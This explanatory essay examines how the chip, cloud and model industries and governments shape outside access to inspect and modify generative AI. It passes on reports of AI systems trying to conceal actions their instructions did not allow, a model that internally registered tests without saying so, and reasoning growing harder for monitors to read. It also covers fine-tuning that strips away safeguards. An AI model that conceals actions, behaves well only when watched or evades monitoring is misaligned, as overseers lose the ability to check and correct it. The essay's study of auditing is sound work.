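# How industry structure, commercial incentives and governments shape whether generative AI can be inspected and modified

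## The parts of a generative AI system and who can reach them

Generative AI systems are computer programs that produce text, images, sound or software code on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. Nobody writes out the rules by which such a program answers. A training process derives them from very large collections of examples and stores them as billions of numbers, called weights. Reading the program line by line therefore tells an outsider very little about what it will do, and anyone who wants to check or correct it needs some other way in. Inspectability is the degree to which people outside the developer can examine a system's data, weights, code and behaviour. Modifiability is how far anyone can change the system, and who has the power to do so. (A companion notion, observability, concerns how well outsiders can follow the industry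 around a model: its owners, suppliers and contracts.)

Technology determines part of who can reach each part of a generative AI system, and political economy determines much of the rest. Political economy is the arrangement of ownership, markets and state power around an activity, and the study of how that arrangement shapes the activity. For a chatbot, it includes who owns the chips and the model, what the owner gains from secrecy, and what governments buy, forbid or demand.

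### One answer, three layers

When someone asks a chatbot about a headache, the question goes first to the application, the product that the user sees. Besides the chat window, an application usually contains standing instructions from its operator, which the user does not see, and filters that block some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, classifies OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

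The application passes the text to the model, which is a trained neural network. The model cuts the text into fragments called tokens, turns them into numbers and runs those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. The weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes, determine the score the model gives each token that could come next. The system then uses a sampling rule to pick one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

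The arithmetic runs on specialised chips in a data centre. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion weights, takes up 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight, and one Nvidia H100 chip holds 80. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running the model takes at least eight of these chips, which cost about $200,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers and electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. Once the model has produced an answer, the answer passes back through the application, where another filter may block it.

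Three different companies can own these layers. A clinic's chatbot may come from a software vendor that pays to use a developer's model, and the developer may rent its chips from a cloud company. Because faults can arise at any of these points, *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes separate audits of the provider's organisation, the model and the application. Some risks can be managed only once the use is known, while others, such as a bad choice of training data, are best handled before a vendor starts using the model.

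### The five parts of a model

Pre-training data makes up most of what goes into a model. It consists of files of text, images or sound, with billions or trillions of examples. An examiner who has these files can search them for private records, copyrighted books and abusive material. The examiner can also check whether they contain the questions of a public test, in which case a high score on that test means little. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used datasets.

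Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights. The data usually consists of sample conversations, questions with approved answers, and ratings by paid workers. An examiner can use it to see which behaviour the developer rewarded and whose judgement counted. If the raters came from a narrow group, the model may have picked up that group's biases.

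The architecture is the plan of the network, meaning the number of layers, their size and how they connect. It fits in a short configuration file and shows roughly what the model costs to run, but almost nothing about how it behaves. The weights are a very large file of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights has a working model, and can run it, watch its internal activity and train it further. The last part is the code for training the model and generating output. The training scripts show how the developer filtered the data and which settings it chose. They also save an examiner a lot of work, because finding workable settings for fine-tuning often takes weeks or months, according to Casper and colleagues.

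A developer can publish any of these parts and keep the others private. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, contrast this with ordinary software, where openness mostly meant access to the source code. A model can have public weights and secret training data, so readers can't tell from the word "open" alone which parts are public.

### Levels of access

The usual scale for describing access comes from *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman, who worked at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. An API is a paid connection through which outsiders send inputs to a model and receive outputs without holding the model. The table uses the later version of the scale, and the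 examples, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Read what the developer chooses to publish | Flamingo (Google) |
| Chat or another hosted application | Type requests and read the results | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send requests in bulk from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train the model on new examples without receiving its weights | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
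| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter a private copy | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Full release | Study the data and code as well, and repeat the training | BLOOM (BigScience), with some limits on use |

The newer scale rightly drops staged release, because staging describes when access is given rather than how deep it goes. OpenAI released its model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and by the end anyone could download it. A leak can also disrupt the timetable. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

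Solaiman described a trade-off along the whole scale, with more open systems being easier to audit but harder to control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still starts from this scale, but objects that every step is a developer's decision about its own interface and proposes that regulators administer the tiers. Access also depends on hardware, since permission to download a model does not supply the eight chips needed to run it. Solaiman and colleagues think a very large open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) may be out of reach in practice for many researchers.

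### Testing from outside and looking inside

Auditors describe levels of access with terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access lets them only send inputs and study outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and the model's internal activity, while grey-box access gives them a partial view, such as the probabilities behind each chosen token. Casper and colleagues added "outside-the-box" access for everything around the model: training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

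In black-box testing, an examiner can run thousands of standard questions, try to trick the system by hand, or use a program to search for inputs that make it fail. These tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently can only compare pairs of answers when testing from outside. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from it. If no classifier succeeds, that is better evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to users' politics. It is not proof, since the classifier might be too weak, and Casper and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

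Auditors can also use fine-tuning to examine a model. Safety training may only suppress an ability, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can find out whether the ability is still there. To trace a fault to its origin, the auditor needs the data and documents as well as the weights.

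*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for any informative audit. It adds that such access carries less risk than deeper access and that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. The first claim seems right, because an auditor who studied only the weights would miss the filters and instructions around them. But the guarantee is too strong, at least for a model behind an API. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers sometimes swap in weaker or compressed versions under heavy load without telling evaluators, and that updates in the middle of an evaluation have invalidated earlier results.

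Later work has refined these categories. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat access to the model, information about it and time as three separate quantities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Researchers also draw the boundaries between categories differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues had placed it on the white-box side.

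A developer can allow deep examination of a model without releasing it publicly. It can let auditors analyze the model's internals through a special interface while the weights stay on its own servers, or it can bring them on site, as nuclear inspectors visit plants. Both arrangements carry some risk of leaks. Even token probabilities can let a skilled outsider reconstruct details of the architecture. But Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators "rarely — if ever" receive training data, model internals or even basic training documentation.

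### Ways of changing a system

Retraining from scratch is the most thorough change, since it can remove whatever the model learned from its original data. For a leading model, only the developer and a few rich rivals can afford it, and the rivals would also need the data and code. Fine-tuning is far cheaper. The developer and anyone else with the weights can do it, and API customers can do it on the provider's terms if the provider sells the service. Fine-tuning also makes it easy for people to remove a model's safeguards.

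Steering changes the model's internal activity while it computes an answer, without changing its weights, for instance by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to make the output more cautious. It requires write access to the model's internal states, which Charnock and colleagues class as white-box access, so in practice only developers and others who hold the weights can do it. Instructions and filters are part of the application. Its operator can rewrite them in an afternoon, but an API customer cannot change the filters that the provider runs.

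The host of a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, can withdraw the model or correct it for every user at once. Nobody can do this once the weights are published. Hosting sites can take the files down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that existing copies survive and that developers cannot make people who have them install an update.

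### A hospital and a regulator find the same fault

A hypothetical medical chatbot helps nurses calculate children's doses of paracetamol. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) should get 300 milligrams. The chatbot sometimes treats the 44 as kilograms and recommends 660 milligrams. One hospital notices the error, and a regulator learns of it from another hospital.

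In the first case, both have only API access. The hospital can send 1,000 dosing questions with varied units and count the errors. If 30 answers are wrong, it knows the error rate is around 3 per cent for questions of that kind. It can then add an instruction to convert every weight to kilograms, and put an ordinary calculator between the chatbot and the nurse to catch any dose outside the safe range. If the next 1,000 questions produce no errors, that is some reassurance, but a system with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent would still produce no errors in 1,000 questions about one time in twenty (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.05). The result also stops being valid when the provider changes the model, which may happen without notice. The hospital can also fine-tune the model if the provider allows it, or stop using the product.

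The regulator can run the same questions and document the fault in the model that other hospitals use through the same API. To test the product as nurses use it, with each hospital's own instructions and filters, it would also need access to each hospital's application. It cannot tell whether the error comes from the weights or from the instructions, filters or other software the provider runs with them, and it cannot repair anything itself. It can press the provider for a correction, and here the closed model has an advantage, because one correction on the provider's servers reaches every hospital.

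The hospital is much better off if it can download the weights. It can then run one fixed version on its own machines, which keeps test results valid and patient data in the building. Solaiman and colleagues list both among the benefits of local hosting. Its engineers can check whether the model's internal activity separates pounds from kilograms. They can also fine-tune the model on corrected examples, test it again and keep the better version. The hospital has to pay for chips and staff with these skills, which a small hospital may not be able to afford, although some smaller models run on a single chip.

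Having the weights makes it easier for the regulator to inspect the model but harder to get errors corrected. The regulator can examine its own copy for as long as it likes without asking the developer. But each hospital may have fine-tuned its version and written its own instructions, so the regulator would have to collect those versions one by one to see what hospitals are running. If the developer publishes corrected weights, the error remains at any hospital that doesn't install them. Neither the regulator nor a hospital can tell from the weights whether the mistake began with mislabelled examples in the training data. They would need the data, which a developer may keep private even when it publishes the weights.

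## The claim that inspection and modification depend on industry and government

The hospital and the regulator in the dosing example could do only what the provider's decisions allowed. In *Observe, inspect, modify*, Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch (2023) treat this kind of dependence as a general feature of generative AI. They set three conditions for overseeing a system such as ChatGPT: industrial observability, public inspectability and technical modifiability.

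Industrial observability covers the links between the products people use and the chips and data centres behind them. Public inspectability is mainly about the model. Technical modifiability includes making the model add a digital watermark, a signal that identifies its output as AI-made. Ferrari later compared the industry to a tree, with applications at the top, models as the trunk and computing infrastructure underneath. A change to the models can affect both the applications and the infrastructure.

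*Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), an edited version of the article's introduction published by van Dijck's research programme AlgoSoc, presents each condition as a matter of degree. Solaiman's scale of release illustrates this for inspectability, with steps between staff-only access and full release. A regulator can therefore demand to see the fine-tuning data, for example, without requiring the release of the weights. This room for bargaining is why the article calls AI systems "negotiable objects".

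The conditions are also said to depend on one another, so that watching the industry is futile if nobody can inspect and modify the systems. A regulator may know whose model and servers a hospital's chatbot uses and still not know why it gets doses wrong. In the other direction, AlgoSoc states that inspection and modification "never occur in a political-economic vacuum", so the industry and government structures around them need close observation. This is weaker than claiming that inspection would otherwise be futile, since an inspection could succeed even if nobody had mapped the industry. Ferrari later gave a stronger reason for starting with the industry, arguing that regulators cannot say what they are regulating until they know how a model fits into its surroundings.

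### What exactly is the thing to regulate?

Scholars of science and technology use the term "regulatory object" for the thing that officials understand themselves to be regulating. Ferrari explains the idea with two older cases, which show that establishing a regulatory object takes work. Javier Lezaun studied how governments made genetically modified crops traceable. Officials needed an unambiguous label for each modified organism, so that it had a place in their records, and a standard method for detecting it anywhere between the farm and the table. Robert Seyfert studied the German law on high-frequency trading, in which computer programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Officials had to separate the trading algorithm from the firm that used it and from the platform it traded on before they could say which algorithms were manipulative.

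Generative AI raises both difficulties. A rule that "the system" must not give wrong doses could apply to the hospital's instructions, the vendor's filters or the developer's weights, and each organization can say another is responsible. The system also keeps changing as developers update it and customers fine-tune it. Ferrari contrasts it with an aircraft, whose engines and propellers regulators approve before the aircraft enters the market.

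The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. Each version of a model is a fixed set of files, and a regulator that had the files could identify the version exactly by computing a digital fingerprint of them. For a closed model, only the company under examination has the files, so the detection method that worked for crops depends on that company. Brundage and colleagues found that providers sometimes swap versions without telling evaluators.

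The framework defines the model concretely by treating its five parts separately. For each part, it specifies what form an examiner would see it in, who can change it, and why anyone would. The table combines the two lists.

| Part of the model | Form | Who can change it | Reason to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Text, images or video | Developers, before or during pre-training | Less bias and harmful output; data-protection law |
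| Fine-tuning data | Text, dialogue, labels | Companies that deploy the model | Control over how the model is adapted; data-protection law |
| Architecture | Configuration file | Developers; users, if the model is trainable | Size, training time and energy use; retraining on chosen data |
| Trained weights | Weights file | Developers; users who train from scratch | "No reason to modify" |
| Scripts for training and output | Computer code | Developers; users who train from scratch | Replication, retraining, control of output |

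An examiner can learn about each part of a model from its files or from a model card, a standard document in which the developer describes the model. Model cards are the weaker source, and researchers and politicians have criticised those from OpenAI and Meta for leaving out too much. Dividing a model into parts is still useful because people who want transparency can then request a particular file. A data-protection authority needs the training data, while an official concerned with energy use can start from a short configuration file.

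### Why observability rather than transparency

The framework takes the word "observability" from *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020), which is about online platforms such as YouTube, Airbnb and Facebook. Rieder and Hofmann object to the image of a black box that a regulator opens to look inside. They use "transparency" for a state that exists or doesn't, and "observability" to draw attention to the conditions under which people can keep observing.

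Demands for transparency assume that disclosure makes things visible, that visibility gives insight, and that insight leads to sound regulation. Rieder and Hofmann argue that each of these assumptions can fail. Companies may disclose selectively and present what they show in a flattering way. Even honest disclosure may explain little. In a spam filter that learned from examples, every word in an email contributes to the decision, so an inspector cannot trace the decision to one rule. YouTube uses one network to select hundreds of candidate videos and another to rank them. The results shift as viewers change their habits, so an audit carried out on a single day can soon be out of date.

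They propose instead that observers continuously study a platform's effects on society as well as its code, and that public institutions pay for the lasting expertise this requires. German filling stations already work under such an arrangement and must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, after which the prices appear on websites and in apps. Voluntary arrangements are more fragile. After Facebook opened a library of its advertisements, researchers at New York University built a browser plugin to fill its gaps, and in 2020 the company sent them a cease-and-desist letter. *Outside the Black Box* later applied the concept of observability to the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, and found such measures beginning to appear alongside the more familiar transparency rules.

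Ferrari and colleagues keep the idea of continuing observation but narrow what it covers. For Rieder and Hofmann, observing a platform includes its inner workings, its users' behaviour and its social effects. In the three-condition framework, looking inside the model counts as inspection, and observation is mainly of the industry. This separation is useful in practice because the two tasks need different evidence. Contracts and ownership records show who supplies whom, but not whether a model confuses pounds with kilograms. However, the framework makes effects on users less central, and a study of how chatbots affect schoolchildren does not clearly fit any of the three conditions.

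### The argument in premises

Put into premises, the case for studying political economy along with the technology looks like this:

1. Inspecting a model takes access, and somebody controls that access.
2. Competition, investors and states determine what the controller allows.
3. Findings matter only if somebody can act on them.
4. Therefore, anyone who wants inspection and modification to work must also observe the industry and government structures around the model.

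#### Somebody controls the access

A recent inspection tool shows how much this matters for closed models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the numbers from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. It does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the team checked its findings by other methods.

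The team works at Anthropic and used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It found cases in which the model's internal activity represented a situation as a test but its written output did not mention this. This matters to an examiner because a model that behaves well only when tested would pass. Anthropic published the training code and finished tools for popular open models, so anyone can read a downloaded model this way. Nobody outside Anthropic can do the same to Claude without the company's cooperation, because the method needs internal activity that only Anthropic can record.

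Developers have less control over who can study a system's behaviour than over who can see its data and internal activity. Outsiders can test a chatbot through an ordinary account, and they can sometimes collect data from the pages that users see. Amsterdam began collecting such data from Airbnb in 2017 to study the effect on housing and to check whether landlords obeyed the rules on short-term rentals. Rieder and Hofmann point out, however, that a website's owner can block this collection. Anyone can study published weights, though the developer may hold back the training data. The claim is therefore almost exactly true for the data and internal activity of closed models, but only roughly true for what users can see.

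#### Access does not remove every kind of opacity

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque. A company or state may keep it secret. People may lack the skill to read it. Or the opacity may come from machine learning itself, which uses so many variables that the patterns it finds do not match the way people reason. Only secrecy is plainly a matter of political economy, though lack of skill is partly one, since public budgets affect whether a regulator can employ engineers. If most of the opacity comes from machine learning itself, changes in ownership will not make algorithms much easier to understand.

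Developers have complete access to their own models and a large supply of chips, but they have not fully explained how the models work, so a regulator who gains access to the same files should not expect a full explanation either. On its research page, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's interpretability team writes of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team long aimed to change that by breaking networks into understandable components and describing how these produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has now moved much of its effort to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A Google DeepMind team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).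 Both teams still look inside models.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the evidence for the usual explanation of why networks are hard to interpret, which is that they run out of neurons and pack unrelated concepts into the same ones. For example, one neuron in an image model might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of one well-studied image model. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. Understanding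 most neurons individually would still not fully explain what they do together.

If Cammarata is right, access to a model is more valuable because it would bring more understanding. But outsiders cannot easily check whether the result holds for the leading closed models. The pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds Goodfire's work convincing in many respects but regrets that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to models with secret architectures. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. A deal could give Goodfire's researchers access to OpenAI's leading models but make the researchers less independent of OpenAI.

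Cammarata's example also suggests that technological opacity is partly connected to commercial choices. Engineers changed the architecture to help deep networks learn better, and accidentally made the networks easier to interpret. Progress can also make models harder to inspect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers compete to build more capable models. If greater capability means that less of the reasoning appears in text, an examiner with black-box access learns less from each new model, even if no company has tightened its rules.

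#### What moves the controller

Commercial interest affects disclosure. Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its own models on it. Companies now usually withhold their fine-tuning data, citing competition. Ferrari adds that Microsoft and Amazon profit from wide use of generative AI because they sell the computing power, and so have little economic reason to prevent misuse. This inference from incentives is weaker evidence than a documented decision would be.

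Governments can require providers to open generative AI to inspection or exempt them from doing so. China requires providers to submit their algorithms for a security assessment and to disclose information about their training data. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Germany and France suggested excluding providers of large general-purpose models, which would have freed them from specific duties to open their models to inspection.

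Industry structure shapes what owners allow, but "determine" is too strong a word for the premise, because owners' own judgements about safety, privacy and scientific credit also shape it. Google named the databases it used to fine-tune Med-PaLM, a medical version of its PaLM model, although rivals commonly keep such lists secret. Stanford University took its Alpaca model offline because of safety concerns, not to protect a commercial product. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which involved the misuse of Facebook users' data, platforms restricted the interfaces that researchers had relied on. This made independent research much harder, but the privacy problem was real.

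#### Somebody has to be able to act

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question whether seeing a system is enough to know how it works, and whether knowing how it works is enough to govern it. They doubt that opening a black box would be enough, even where it is possible. For example, if a newspaper prints the dosing chatbot's exact error rate but no authority can order a correction, the provider may still not fix the fault.

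Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, write that outsiders need the ability to organise, power that is not concentrated in one place, and independent sources of information to challenge a company's decisions. Inspection provides only the last. Companies have also run their own consultations. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor object that in such consultations the company often decides which questions people may discuss and what happens to the answers.

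Whether the premise is true depends on what counts as acting. If acting includes a hospital cancelling its contract or adding a calculator, the premise is almost trivially true, because somebody can almost always do something. The premise is false if acting means changing the model itself, since a regulator can restrict a model without modifying its weights, as Italy did when it temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy concerns. "Futile" is also a poor description because the framework's conditions come in degrees, and a little inspection combined with a little power to act is worth something.

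The power to modify can also serve different purposes. China bars people from using "technical means to delete, tamper with, or conceal" the marks on AI-generated content. Ferrari regards watermarking under that regime as a form of censorship, but thinks it could support democratic oversight in the European Union if the leading companies do not control how it works. The software could be identical in both places, so judging the modification requires knowing who ordered it and what they do with the result.

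The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form than its original wording suggests. An auditor can count dosing errors without knowing who owns the data centre, but that knowledge is needed to work out why the auditor got one week of access, whether the access will continue, or who could make the provider respond. The claim that inspection never happens in a vacuum is also too general to test, because some company or government is always involved. It becomes testable when it names a specific structure and a specific effect on access.

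### "No reason to modify" the weights

The entry for trained weights in the framework's table is wrong as it stands, because fine-tuning changes the weights and there are good reasons to do it, such as correcting a model's dosing mistakes. Ferrari explains the entry by saying that weights are the end result of training and that changing them by hand makes no sense, since it would probably harm performance. This is a reasonable argument against editing billions of numbers one at a time, but it doesn't rule out fine-tuning.

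Ferrari does recognise fine-tuning, and places it in the row for fine-tuning data. This is defensible, because engineers choose the examples and the new weights follow from them. But a regulator cannot see from this placement who has the power to fine-tune. A hospital may have excellent corrective examples and be unable to use them because the developer keeps the weights and does not sell a fine-tuning service. The table also leaves out people who download a finished model and train it further, since it lists only developers and users who train from scratch. A better entry would name anyone who holds the weights and any customer the provider allows to fine-tune them. This change would make the table better support for the framework's main claim, because control of the weights is one of the clearest ways ownership decides who can modify a model.

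### The dispute over existential risk

*Observe, inspect, modify* treats AI as open to negotiation, and its abstract contrasts this view with talk of "mysterious forces" and existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future. Ferrari later argued that companies use terms such as "superintelligence" to influence the people who write the rules, and that oversight should start from what the systems are made of. On this view, talk of extinction also presents AI as something that happens to society, when society could decide whether to have it and on what terms.

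The worry about lobbying is serious, because a company that directs attention to a distant catastrophe may face fewer questions about whose books it copied. But belief in existential risk does not imply that AI is mysterious or beyond negotiation. States inspect nuclear plants because the dangers are so large, and someone who thinks a technology could kill everyone has a strong reason to want the public to have the power to ban it.

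Many safety researchers want inspection because they fear such outcomes. Nanda and colleagues choose their interpretability work by whether it helps artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what human minds can) turn out well. Some of the evidence that now motivates these researchers comes from documented events. Lindsey lists cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computer systems, and attempts by such systems to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Investigators need access to a model's internal activity to explain these events, which is an argument for public inspectability on the framework's own terms.

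Ferrari's suspicion is still partly justified, because Lindsey and Nanda work for developers, which have a say in which dangers get investigated and how much the public hears. The two camps also need different kinds of access. Finding copied books or biased examples requires searching the training data, but it may be possible to find hidden misbehaviour without it. In a test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents equipped with the researchers' tool could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. A law could grant either kind of access and omit the other. Even with both, an inspection team with 20 working days would have to choose which search to do thoroughly.

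## Industry concentration in chips, cloud and models

A hospital that dislikes its chatbot provider's terms can switch if another provider offers better ones. The hospital's options depend partly on concentration, the share of the market held by the few largest firms. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the top three or four firms. That total does not show how unevenly those firms divide the market, so competition authorities also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares.

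The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of companies' market shares. If four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the second company then buys the fourth, the shares become 40, 40 and 20 and the index rises to 3,600, while the top-four share stays at 100 per cent. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal sellers scores 100. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

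### Chips, cloud and models are separate markets

Chips are the most concentrated of these markets. IoT Analytics, a market-research firm, estimated that Nvidia had 92 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors in 2024. That share alone puts the index at 8,464 or more. But the estimate covers only graphics processors, and Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Anthropic runs its models on both, and on processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Developers therefore have more choice than Nvidia's share suggests, although they mostly get Google's and Amazon's chips directly from those two companies. All four designers also depend on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, for their most advanced chips.

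Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, cites Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. With the smaller firms included, those shares produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 1,360, well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Amazon lost three points in a year and Google gained three, so the three companies' combined share hardly changed.

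These figures include ordinary storage and web hosting, and far fewer companies can supply the computing for a leading AI model. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI has promised to buy $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion, and Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon will supply more than half of the total. The site is minor and its totals include capacity that buyers may never take up, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but two customers and a few suppliers clearly dominate.

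For closed models, Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm that invests in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. These shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770. The estimate is a year old and leaves out consumers who use chatbots for free, among whom the ranking may be quite different.

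### Why costs favour a few firms

A developer has to pay for training before it knows whether anyone will buy the model. If training costs $500 million, a developer with a million customers must recover $500 from each, while one with 100 million needs only $5. A company that already owns a cloud platform has further advantages, as Marciniak points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). It can reserve scarce chips for itself, offer credits to start-ups and build its own model into software that people already use. A popular application also gives the developer conversations and ratings it can use for fine-tuning, though outsiders cannot tell how much this helps.

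Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of it for computing, according to an amended prospectus of 10 November reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due within twelve months. That is roughly one and a half times the company's annual revenue, which would be about $46 billion at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when Forlini puts revenue at $11.6 billion. Anthropic can commit to this much because it expects to keep growing and because investors will fund it. Its November stock-market listing raised $81.3 billion, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

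New companies can still enter the market. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and Marciniak notes that smaller models, open-weight releases and rented computing capacity have lowered some barriers. But Anthropic grew with money from Amazon and Google, which also rent it chips and sell competing models.

### Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals

Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) use the term "Big AI" for the mutual dependence between AI and the largest technology companies. They traced the investments and partnerships of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and examined the AI products on the companies' cloud platforms. They found that the platforms supply computing, models and tools for building applications, and also act as marketplaces for other developers' models. A competing model may therefore reach its customers through the same three companies. Product listings don't show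 how much customers use each product or how easily they could leave, but later sales figures support the argument. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, could examine the contracts themselves. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about the partnerships between them. Its staff report of January 2025 covered the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic deals. The cloud companies had obtained equity and certain rights to a share of revenue. Depending on the deal, they also had rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to be an exclusive supplier. The developers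 had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services.

The partners also shared intellectual property and confidential technical and financial information. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other companies to get chips and engineers, and expensive for developers to change supplier. They were also concerned that the cloud companies would learn things about AI development that nobody else could. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law. Some companies outside the developer therefore get a close view of closed models, but they get it as investors and competitors, and they have no duty to tell the public what they find.

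The deals have since become larger and less exclusive. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, while OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft kept a stake of about 27 per cent and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI now also has large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity idle, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic can also rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, which bought the rival developer xAI this year.

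The investors have little formal say over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold shares without votes. A trust with no financial interest in the company will generally choose a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Suppliers can still put pressure on a developer without holding votes. The prospectus warns that the cloud companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about Anthropic to compete with it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Such targets give a developer a reason to release products quickly, though this doesn't prove that Google has influenced any particular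 release.

### From market share to access

#### Computing power for independent study

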